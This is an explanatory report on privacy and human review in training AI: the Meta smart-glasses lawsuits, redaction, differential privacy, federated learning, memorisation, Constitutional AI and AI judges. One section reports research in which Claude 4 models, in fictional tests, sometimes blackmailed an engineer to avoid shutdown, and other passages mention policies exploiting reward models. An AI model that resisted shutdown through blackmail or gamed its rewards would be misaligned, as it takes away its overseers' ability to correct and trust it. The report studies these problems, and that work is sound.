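In the United States, two plaintiffs sued Meta and the glasses-maker Luxottica of America on 4 March. They argue that Meta marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that workers in Kenya might watch the footage. The case may depend on Meta's terms, which state that review of people's interactions with its AI "can be automated or manual". *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a privacy lawyer who was unsure whether Meta was liable and thought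 the people being filmed were most at risk.

The plaintiffs added those people to the case on 31 August. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes their argument that even a bystander who agrees to be recorded can't have agreed to inspection by people overseas, because Meta never told bystanders about it. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has found them proven. In October, Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* described the case as a consolidated suit. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) reports that more than 70 people have also sued over the exposure of their intimate images to workers who label data.

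Cole's article is about a letter that Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey sent to Meta in late October. The senators distinguish human review that provides a service the person in the picture has asked for from showing strangers that picture to train AI. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that they asked what images Meta trains on and whether people can have theirs deleted, and that they wanted answers by 25 November.

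The next ruling may come from an Amsterdam court, which Dutch groups asked on 26 November to halt sales of the glasses and to stop Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that the court should rule by 24 December. On 24 November, Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law.

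### Why removing names is only a partial remedy

The obvious fix is redaction, or removing identifying details before anyone reads a chat. Software has to do this, because a person would have to read the details to remove them, but software misses some. Suppose a contractor reads 2,000 chats a week, half of them contain personal information, and each of those has three identifying details. A program that catches 99% of these 3,000 details would still leave 30 a week for that contractor to see.

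Context can identify someone even if the program catches everything on its list. If a user writes that they are deputy head of a school whose head was arrested last week, removing the names of the school and the town won't hide the user from a reader who follows the local news.

Redaction can also remove information the rater needs. Suppose a user writes that they are 78, have stage 4 kidney disease, and have just been told to take 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. They ask whether this is safe. Response A says this is a common dose and suggests taking it with food. Response B says metformin can be dangerous with kidneys this weak and tells the user to call their doctor or pharmacist before the next dose. B is the better response because the drug's US label rules it out at that stage of kidney disease.

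Now suppose the program removes the age, dose and diagnosis from the question and both responses. The rater sees only that someone with an unnamed condition has started metformin. Response A looks sensible and B looks alarmist, so even a careful physician might choose A. Several physicians would probably make the same choice, so checking whether they agree wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the developer then trained the reward model on the original text with these labels, the model would learn to favour responses that reassure kidney patients about a drug that is dangerous for them.

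A program that removed only the user's name and address would avoid this. But the program has to decide which details matter before anyone has read the question, and sometimes one detail both identifies the person and determines the answer. Blurring a face does no harm if the wearer asked about a plant, but it makes the picture useless if they asked about a rash on someone's cheek.

### What providers' terms allow

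Companies also limit human review through their terms, which treat consumers and businesses very differently. The table summarises the privacy pages of three large providers as of late 2025. Companies revise these terms often.

| | Google's Gemini | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read consumers' chats | Trained reviewers, including contractors | Authorised staff and contractors, for purposes such as investigating abuse and improving models | Staff, mainly for safety reviews or when a user sent feedback |
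| How long the company kept them | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats, even if the user deleted them | Until the user deleted them, then usually up to 30 days | Up to 5 years if the user allowed training; otherwise it removed deleted chats within 30 days |
| How consumers could opt out of training | Turn off activity history | Turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off the model training setting |
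| Business customers | No human review or training outside the customer's organisation without permission | No training by default | No training by default |

Google warned users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It also separated chats from users' accounts before reviewers read them, which protects a user's identity only if the text doesn't reveal it.

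Opting out of training didn't rule out human access. OpenAI, for example, generally kept data from business customers' software for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and authorised people could read it for that purpose. If a ChatGPT user who had opted out clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation. A user who rates one answer about their divorce may not realise that they are also sharing everything they said before it.

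According to The Decoder, Meta stores voice recordings from its glasses for product improvement only if the user actively consents, but users can't turn off the processing that the assistant needs to work. Meta told the BBC that it gets "clear user consent" for human review. Even if every wearer has consented, that doesn't cover other people in the footage, such as the wife in the bedroom.

### The legal basis in Europe

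Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Article 6 lists six, and commercial AI training usually relies on consent or legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, the company must have a lawful purpose and need the data to achieve it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that purpose. Under Article 9, a company that uses sensitive data, including data about health or a person's sex life, must meet a further condition, such as explicit consent.

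The company that decides why and how to use the data keeps this duty when it hires a contractor, and it needs a contract that binds the contractor to its instructions. The EU has not recognised Kenya's privacy law as adequate, so a company sending Europeans' data there needs another safeguard, such as standard clauses approved by the European Commission.

Unlike chatbot users, bystanders filmed by the glasses mostly can't read the terms and consent. Soares cites a survey by HateAid, a German campaign group, in which 61% of adults didn't recognise the glasses' light as a recording signal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (October 2026). It explains that someone who films only for private use is generally exempt from the GDPR, but the companies behind the glasses and their AI are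 not. Those companies also can't leave it to the wearer to inform bystanders.

The EDPB considers legitimate interests "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training AI on bystanders' data, according to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026). Hamburg's regulator had gone further a month earlier, concluding that neither consent nor legitimate interests could be a legal basis for such training, as reported in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026). The EDPB's statement isn't binding on any particular company.

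The regulators were writing about glasses, but their reasoning could also apply to chats. A user who asks how to look after a mother with dementia can consent to a reviewer reading their own details, but not their mother's.

Redaction rarely takes data outside data protection law, because text is still personal data if someone could use other information to link it back to a person. Redaction still helps with the balancing test. Europrivacy, repeating the EDPB's guidance, notes that replacing identifying details can make it easier to rely on legitimate interests.

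The law may soon become more favourable to developers. In October 2026, EU governments backed changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interests as a basis for AI training. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, but according to Soares, the governments removed it, so a company could sometimes continue after an objection. The changes would make it easier to justify training on ordinary chats, but a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people in them.

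### The limits of US health privacy law

The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main US rule on health privacy, covers patient information held by insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data for them. It generally doesn't cover symptoms that people type into a consumer chatbot themselves. The rule would therefore cover the metformin question if the patient's doctor asked it through a hospital's system, but not if the patient asked a consumer chatbot.

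A company that runs such a system for a hospital must sign a contract limiting what it does with patients' information. Its staff may be able to read the system's answers to check their quality for that hospital. Training a general model to sell to others is a different purpose that usually requires each patient's written authorisation or data that no longer identifies anyone.

The rule gives two ways to de-identify data. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small, or the company can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photographs, most addresses, and dates more specific than a year. If the company uses the second method, it must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify the patient. Ages under 90, doses and diagnoses can stay, so a rater could still see everything that mattered in the metformin question. Legal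 de-identification can therefore impair a rater's judgement less than a crude redaction program. But the company needs the hospital's permission to do it, and it is hard to be sure that every identifier has been removed from long free-text notes.

### The comparisons that developers don't get

A developer gets no human comparisons from chats or footage that people aren't allowed to see. The contractors' estimates give a rough idea of how much data a strict rule would remove. If Meta had discarded every chat with personal information, the contractor who saw it in more than half of their chats would have had less than half left to review. The remaining chats would also have been a poor sample, with plenty of trivia questions and few about a user's own illness, debts or marriage.

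The gap is harder to measure for business use, because providers would have to publish how much of their traffic is closed to reviewers and what people use it for, and they treat such details as commercially sensitive. The gap is probably largest for clinicians' questions about patients, lawyers' questions about clients and companies' unreleased code, because this material is confidential and comes from accounts that providers exclude by default.

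A developer may not notice the effect in its own tests. Suppose 30% of requests are closed to reviewers, and the reward model picks the better response 75% of the time on open requests but only 65% on closed ones. Its accuracy across all requests is 72%, but the developer will measure 75%, because its test comparisons, like its training data, come only from open requests.

Developers can partly fill the gap with invented cases, as Meta did for Llama 2 and OpenAI did for HealthBench. But the writer of an invented case may not think to leave out the most important symptom or paste in three pages of irrelevant test results, as a real patient might.

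Another solution is to have people who already have access to the data do the rating. A hospital's own clinicians could compare a model's answers to real questions about their patients, and the data would never leave the hospital. But this would be slow. If 20 clinicians each spent an hour a week on it and took five minutes per comparison, they would produce 240 comparisons a week. They would need more than eight weeks to reach 2,000, roughly the minimum for a useful reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

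## Apple's private polling: learning from data that no reviewer sees

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell their children about a divorce, and the developer wants to learn from the conversation. It could leak in three ways. A contractor may read it, as Meta's contractors did. A hacker or a curious employee could later get the copy the company stores. And a model trained on it may repeat parts of it to other users.

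Most methods for learning from private material stop only one or two of these leaks. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the method on existing data but haven't reported using it in a product.

| Method | Hides the content from reviewers | Hides it from the company | Keeps it out of the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones vote on invented emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apple has used it |
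| Each rater's choice is sometimes reversed | Only the choice | Only the choice | Only the choice | Tested |
| Random noise during training | No | No | Yes, within limits | Tested |
| Invented prompts modelled on real ones | Yes | No | Yes, within limits | Tested |
| Training on users' own devices | Yes | Mostly | Only if combined with noise | Tested |

### How phones vote on invented emails

Apple wanted to improve features such as email summaries, but it had promised not to train its models on users' private data. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) explains that this promise made it hard to collect enough training data. In April 2025, Apple described a way to learn what people's emails are like without collecting them.

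Apple first has a language model, with no access to anyone's mail, write a large set of messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis the next day. Apple turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length. It then sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share Device Analytics, Apple's usage statistics.

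Each device takes a small sample of its owner's recent emails, computes their embeddings and finds the invented message closest to them. It sends Apple a vote for that message, without an IP address or an ID that could link the vote to an Apple Account. Apple counts the votes and uses the most popular messages to generate training or test data. It can also run another round with variations on those messages, such as replacing tennis with soccer.

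A vote could still reveal something private, for example that a phone's mail most resembles a message about chemotherapy. Devices therefore add noise by sometimes voting at random. Apple uses the same system for Genmoji, its custom emoji, to learn which phrases people type. It sets the noise level so that it can discover only phrases that hundreds of people use.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Apple sends 1,000 messages to 100,000 phones. Each phone votes for its closest match half the time and for a random message otherwise, so every message gets about 50 random votes. If the tennis message is the closest match for 3,000 phones, it gets about 1,500 more votes from them, or about 1,550 in all. Apple can subtract the 50 and double the rest to estimate how many phones matched. A message that matches only one phone gets about 50 votes, and chance alone moves that total by about 7, so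 the total reveals almost nothing about that phone.

Polling helps Apple choose its training data, but it doesn't produce a reward. A vote for the tennis message doesn't show which of two summaries of it is better, so someone or something still has to judge the summaries. Because the message is invented, a rater can read it without invading anyone's privacy.

The method also can't find topics that are missing from the invented messages. Every phone has a closest message, even if it isn't very close, and later rounds only explore variations on the messages chosen most often. The noise is also designed to hide rare emails. Apple will therefore learn a lot about meeting invitations and very little about unusual messages, which may be the ones its models summarise worst.

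### Apple's change of course

Apple kept its promise about training data for more than a year. It repeated the promise in a January summary of its datasets (Apple, 2026) and again in June, when it introduced its third generation of models. Those models went through several stages of reinforcement learning, though Apple didn't say where the rewards came from. In-house graders judged the finished models' responses.

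In September 2026, Apple began asking users for permission to train on their interactions. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) describes a new Siri setup screen with two choices, "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Miller's explanation that Apple collects the same types of data as before, but now also trains its foundation models on them. It also quotes a report that "review personnel" may see the data, and that it is unclear whether they work for Apple or a contractor.

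Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October, describes how review works under the older Siri setting. Graders may read some of the requests and Siri's responses, but only Apple employees may listen to the audio. A random identifier that changes several times an hour replaces the user's account. Reviewers may see the names of a user's contacts if they need them to judge a response. Meta had the same difficulty with personalised chats. Apple can keep the data for two years and the reviewed part for longer.

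Apple also continues to collect noisy statistics. A privacy page that Apple updated on 14 September still mentions aggregate trends from people who share Device Analytics, but it does not specifically mention the email polling. Apple may have added the new setting because polling can show what people write about, but not whether Siri understood them.

### Putting a number on privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data barely changes what an organisation releases. It compares two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. For any result that the organisation might release,

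P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε, pronounced epsilon, sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that your data is in the dataset. After seeing the result, they can be at most 73% sure if ε is 1, 98% sure if it is 4 and 99.97% sure if it is 8. Many methods also allow a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails.

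When each phone adds its own noise, the guarantee is based on comparing two phones with different true answers. In the polling example, a phone whose mail matches the tennis message votes for it 50.05% of the time, and any other phone 0.05% of the time. The ratio is 1,001, so ε is 6.9. Voting at random half the time gives fairly weak protection when there are 1,000 options.

An ε of 1 would require each phone to vote truthfully only 0.17% of the time. The 3,000 matching phones would then add about 5 votes to a background of about 100, too few for Apple to distinguish from chance. More efficient ways of encoding a vote need far fewer phones, but the guarantee still works best for a company with very many users.

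Apple hasn't given an ε for the email polling. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, an older document, gives an ε of 4 for learning when Safari users want videos to play automatically, with at most two reports a day. If that ε applies to each report, the daily total could reach 8. According to *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, Apple's earlier system for such statistics reached hundreds of millions of users, so noisy voting can work in a real product.

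### Hiding a rater's choice

The same idea can protect a comparison. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way for people to answer embarrassing survey questions without revealing the truth about themselves. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies it to a choice between two responses. The system sends the rater's true choice with probability

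e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise sends the opposite one. At an ε of 1, it reverses 27% of the choices. If 80% of raters prefer response A, about 64% of the choices that arrive will favour it.

Unlike ordinary rater error, this noise has a known rate, so the developer can work backwards from 64% to 80%. But the estimate is less precise, so the developer needs about 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels to compensate, where p is the probability of sending the true choice.

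| ε | True choice sent | Labels needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 times |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times |

A chatbot with millions of users could easily collect 4.7 times as many thumbs-up ratings. A developer paying physicists by the hour probably couldn't afford that many more, and would have less reason to collect them, since a paid rater's choice is rarely confidential.

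The guarantee also weakens as one person answers more questions. If someone makes ten comparisons, each with an ε of 1, the guarantee for all ten together has an ε of 10. An observer who combines the ten noisy answers may be able to infer the person's politics quite accurately.

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) studies a case where the choices themselves, people's answers to the World Values Survey, are sensitive. It trains models to predict a group's typical answer and compares randomised response with two other methods, including the exponential mechanism, which picks an answer at random but favours answers that more people gave.

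In the standard form of this mechanism, the odds between two answers are e^(ε × difference in votes / 2). Suppose ε is 1 and a group of 10 people splits 6 to 4. The mechanism picks the majority's answer 73% of the time, the same as randomised response applied to the group's answer. If 100 people split 60 to 40, the mechanism picks the majority's answer more than 99.99% of the time, while randomised response still picks it only 73% of the time. One person's vote hardly affects the result in a large group, so very little noise is enough to hide it.

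Randomised response protects only the choice, and in most chatbot conversations the prompt is much more sensitive than the choice. In the divorce example, the developer wouldn't know for certain which answer the parent preferred, but it would still have the question and all the details about the marriage in it. A contractor could read the question, the developer would store it and the model could memorise it.

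### Adding noise during training

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) distinguishes protecting only the choice from protecting the prompt, the responses and the choice together. The usual way to protect all three is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step, DP-SGD calculates how each example would change the model's weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and adds random noise to the total. This prevents any single example from having much influence on the final model.

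Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to apply this to the whole of RLHF. They added noise at all three stages: teaching the model to summarise from examples, fitting the reward model, and training the policy with PPO. They also assumed that each person's data appears in only one stage, so the whole process has the same ε as each stage. If one person's data appeared in all three, the three ε values would add up.

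The reward model needs added noise even though the policy's training is noisy too. The privacy calculation for DP-SGD relies on each step using only a small random sample of the data. If the reward model isn't private, every score it gives depends on all the comparisons it trained on, so every step of policy training does too, and the calculation no longer holds. Once the reward model is private, policy training can use its scores freely, because no later calculation can weaken a differential privacy guarantee. PPO normally makes several passes over the same batch of responses, but Wu and colleagues made only one to keep the privacy calculation simple.

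They tested the method on Reddit summaries with 179,000 of the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The table shows how much reinforcement learning raised the average reward of the model from the first stage. An ordinary reward model, without noise, scored all the summaries.

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.22 | +0.05 | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
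| GPT-2 Medium | −0.09 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.21 | +1.06 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | +0.63 | +0.54 | +0.42 | +0.95 |

With ε at 1, reinforcement learning made all three models worse. With ε at 4, the smallest model kept 20% of the normal gain and the largest kept 57%, which fits a common finding that noise harms larger models less. The largest model did best with ε at 2 and then got worse as the privacy requirement loosened, which the privacy requirement can't explain. Wu and colleagues say they need to tune the settings more to understand this result, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 probably mean little.

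Privacy lowered scores much less on an easier task, writing positive film reviews, for which a ready-made sentiment classifier supplied the reward. GPT-2 Large averaged 3.20 with ε = 4 and 3.32 without privacy.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were tiny by current standards. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary direct preference optimisation on several benchmarks and families of models, under what it calls a strict privacy constraint. It protects each comparison separately and leaves for future work the protection of a user's contributions as a whole. This is a serious gap for a chatbot, because the same person may rate hundreds of answers.

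The decoupled method adds noise only when fitting the reward model. If the prompts used to train the policy aren't private, this is enough to protect the comparisons, and PPO can run normally. But neither version of private training hides the real data from the company or its raters, because they have to collect and judge it first.

### Inventing the prompts instead

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives raters synthetic prompts instead of users' real ones. The developer trains a text generator on real instructions with differential privacy, uses it to write new ones, and selects a subset that resembles the real instructions more closely than the full set does. Raters judge responses to the selected prompts, and the policy trains on the same prompts.

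The selection step raised the win rate against a baseline by 8.6% in relative terms for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learning to follow instructions. In an RLHF experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the invented instructions worked about as well as real ones.

The developer still has to store the real instructions to train the generator. Apple's polling avoids this storage, but Apple learns only which of its own messages came closest to the real ones, while the generator can learn from the full text. Neither method can supply the unusual details of one person's case, because differential privacy is meant to hide them. A generator could learn that people often ask about kidney disease and medication, but it would probably miss a rare combination of illnesses.

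### Training on users' own devices

In federated learning, each device trains a model on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a server, which averages them. A phone could learn from its owner's preferences this way without sending the conversations anywhere. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) introduced one such system, FedBiscuit. Most phones can't train a large language model, so in FedBiscuit they train only a selector that picks the better of two responses. The server can then use the combined selector much like a reward model.

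*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) points out that each device has little data, which may cover only one kind of preference. One person's choices may show only what makes an answer helpful, and another's only what makes it harmful. A developer with all the data in one place could see that these are separate considerations, but the data on a single phone can't show this, and averaging the phones' models may blur the two together.

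Keeping the data on the phone also doesn't guarantee privacy. The weight changes can reveal something about the examples that produced them, and the finished model may still memorise text. A developer can have devices encrypt their changes so that the server can read only their total, and can add noise to stop the model memorising text. But the noise brings back the loss of quality that Wu and colleagues measured.

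### How much does a model memorise?

A developer that doesn't add noise may still get some protection from the reward model. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether Google's models would repeat their training data. They had Gemini Ultra write 6,554 Python examples about cryptography, and added invented personal details to some of them, such as a file path containing someone's name. They counted an example as memorised if a model given the start reproduced what came next almost exactly, and a similar model that hadn't trained on the example did not.

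| How the model used the examples | Ordinary code memorised | Personal file paths repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to write them directly | 17.6% | 50% |
| Trained with a reward model that had learned from them | 0.9% | 0% |
| Learned directly from preferences, without a reward model | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

The large difference between the first two rows makes sense because a reward model passes on only a score for each response, which carries very little information about the text. The last row used identity preference optimisation, which is related to direct preference optimisation and trains the policy on the examples themselves. Dropping the reward model can therefore make leaks more likely. The comparison is imperfect because the last row used Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters while the others used a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini, and because the file paths hardly leaked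 in either kind of preference training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove what a model has already memorised. Of 319 ordinary examples memorised in an earlier stage, between 43% and 47% remained memorised afterwards. With a strong KL penalty, the model repeated personal file paths in 54.8% of cases, as often as before reinforcement learning. With the weakest penalty, this fell to 12.6%. The penalty that keeps a model from exploiting its reward model therefore also preserves its memory of private text. The model memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning itself, even after 70 passes through the data.

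Pappu and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to use users' sensitive data in reward models at low risk. This is reasonable if the concern is that a model will repeat text word for word. But testing how often a model completes its training examples can't rule out other ways of extracting them, whereas differential privacy limits every method of extraction.

The reward model can also reveal what it was trained on. In the same experiment, reward models trained on the personal file paths scored them far above other paths, while a reward model trained without them scored both kinds similarly. Someone who obtained the reward model could use its scores to test guesses about the training data, so a developer would need to guard it as carefully as the conversations.

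## Constitutional AI and DeepSeek-R1: rewards from a model or a program

Apple's polling and noisy training can hide what people write, but someone still has to judge the responses. A developer can have a language model judge them, which researchers call AI feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known early example. If the task has a definite answer, a program can check the response instead, which gives a verifiable reward. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, showed how much verifiable rewards could improve a model.

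### Sixteen principles in place of harm labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a chatbot that refuses harmful requests and explains why. Anthropic's earlier chatbot, trained on human comparisons, often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because its raters had rewarded evasion. Fixing this with RLHF would have meant collecting new human comparisons. With AI feedback, the researchers could rewrite the instructions and have a model relabel the responses.

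The researchers started with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. In the paper's example, the prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to list what was harmful or illegal in its response, and to rewrite the response without those things. The new version advised against hacking as an invasion of privacy. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt, each using one of 16 written principles picked at random. They then trained a language model on the revisions from 182,831 prompts, together with helpful responses to ordinary requests.

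Critiquing the responses mattered less than revising them. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them.

In the next stage, a model replaced the raters. The newly trained chatbot wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model received the conversation, the two responses marked A and B, and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The probabilities it gave to A and B served as the label for that pair.

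A human choice is all or nothing, but this label could be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the penalty is then lowest when A scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than B. A doubtful judgement therefore pushes the scores only slightly apart. Bai and colleagues found that these labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they had the judge reason step by step first, its labels moved close to 0 or 1. With a label of 0.99, the penalty is lowest when the scores differ by 4.6, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

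Finally, they trained a reward model on the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the AI judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people, and trained the policy against it. People also wrote the principles, the judge's worked examples and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and evaluated the finished models.

Those evaluators found the new models less harmful than models trained entirely on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. But the test favoured Constitutional AI. The evaluators had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were equally harmless, while the raters who supplied the older harm labels did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearer instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

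AI labels didn't prevent overoptimisation either. With too much training, the policy became harsh or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to hostile prompts. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### A tenth of the price of a human label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested AI labels against human labels for the same comparisons, which Bai and colleagues hadn't done. The team, at Google, took existing human comparisons, including Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, and had PaLM 2 Large, then Google's leading language model, label the same pairs. They trained a small policy on each set of labels, and people judged the results.

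| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Responses to harmful prompts judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained with AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness.

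Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of an AI label from GPT-4's prices in 2023. The judge ran twice per comparison, reading 830 tokens and writing 61 each time, which came to about $0.06. A human label cost about $0.67, based on the price of labelling 304 words at Google's labelling service. Labelling all 92,000 Reddit comparisons would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans. Neither figure includes setting up the system or training the raters.

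Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. A small version of PaLM 2 scored each response from 1 to 10 as the policy trained, so there was no reward model to go out of date. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained using the same judge with a reward model. The figure was 56% after adjusting for length. Scoring responses directly nearly eliminates the labelling delay, but the judge has to run on every response.

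Both studies are dated. Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters, and Google has since replaced PaLM 2. The studies' prices and accuracy figures are a poor guide to current judges, but developers still have to check for the same biases. Lambert describes how the use of AI feedback has since spread from comparing responses to scoring them against rubrics, as in the work on HealthBench.

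### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

Anthropic's 16 principles have grown into a document of about 20,000 words, which the company uses in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors. The earlier constitution relied on explicit principles, while the new one emphasizes judging each situation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

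*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains part of how Anthropic trains on it. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' training in good behaviour had been ordinary RLHF chats without tools, and it didn't carry over when they acted as agents. The reward model had a similar gap. When the researchers used it to select examples of good behaviour in such situations, the examples worked even less well than those selected by a language model with written instructions.

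The most efficient fix was to train Claude to give advice. Claude wrote prompts, based on sections of the constitution, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma. It then answered each prompt and rewrote the answer with the relevant section in its context, much like the revisions of 2022. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of this data reduced its rate of misbehaviour in three fictional tests from 22% to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Training on 30 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests, selected only for good behaviour, reduced the rate to 15%.

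Anthropic also trains models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. Developers still need rewards consistent with the constitution.

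No rater compares responses in these steps, so slow labelling and a shortage of experts don't delay them. But the method depends on Claude understanding the constitution well enough to improve its own answers, and on people noticing when it doesn't.

### What AI judges get wrong

An AI judge may prefer a response because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to PaLM 2 in both orders. The large version picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56%, nearly always the second.

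They averaged the results from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when A comes second. The average is 55%, a weak preference for A. Averaging removes the effect of position, but if the judge always picks whichever answer comes first, the average is 50% and the label gives no information about which answer is better.

Asking the same judge repeatedly is less helpful than asking several people. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 separately reasoned judgements, agreement with human choices fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the reasoning.

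The researchers tested the AI only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident. These pairs were probably easier, which may explain why the 78.0% is higher than the 73% to 77% agreement among the people who labelled the Reddit summaries.

Length is harder to correct for. Both trained policies wrote summaries about 23% longer than the starting model's, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the policy trained on AI labels beat the starting model 59% of the time instead of 71%, and the one trained on human labels 61% instead of 73%. More than half of each policy's lead over 50% was therefore due to length, whether the labels came from people or AI.

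Judges may also favour their own responses, as Patwardhan and colleagues noted about GDPval. The risk seems greatest when a model scores itself. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. People still preferred the trained policy's helpful responses to the original's 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by judging itself, at least on everyday requests. The researchers could be confident of this only because people did the final evaluation.

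Everyday requests are an easy test for a judge model because it can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. On a question it can't solve, it may reward a response that makes the same mistake it would have made. If the policy is a related model, that mistake may be common in its responses, and a second copy of the judge would probably miss it too, so a human expert would still have to find it. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

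AI judges are better for confidentiality than human judges if they run where the data is already stored. A hospital could use one on its own servers to compare answers to the metformin question without removing the patient's age, dose and diagnosis or showing them to a contractor. A model trained on the results could still memorise the text, and using an outside company's judge would mean sending the text to that company.

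A judge that runs in a hospital or on a phone may also have to be smaller. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the smallest PaLM 2 matched people's choices only 62.7% of the time. Models that run on modest hardware are much better now, but the hospital's clinicians would still need to check a sample of the judgements.

### DeepSeek-R1: an answer key as the reward

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided judges for reasoning problems because they had found that reward models were too easy to exploit in long training runs. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had not been trained to answer questions. They trained it by reinforcement learning alone and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

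The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the system ran the code on a set of tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between the right markers, and neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

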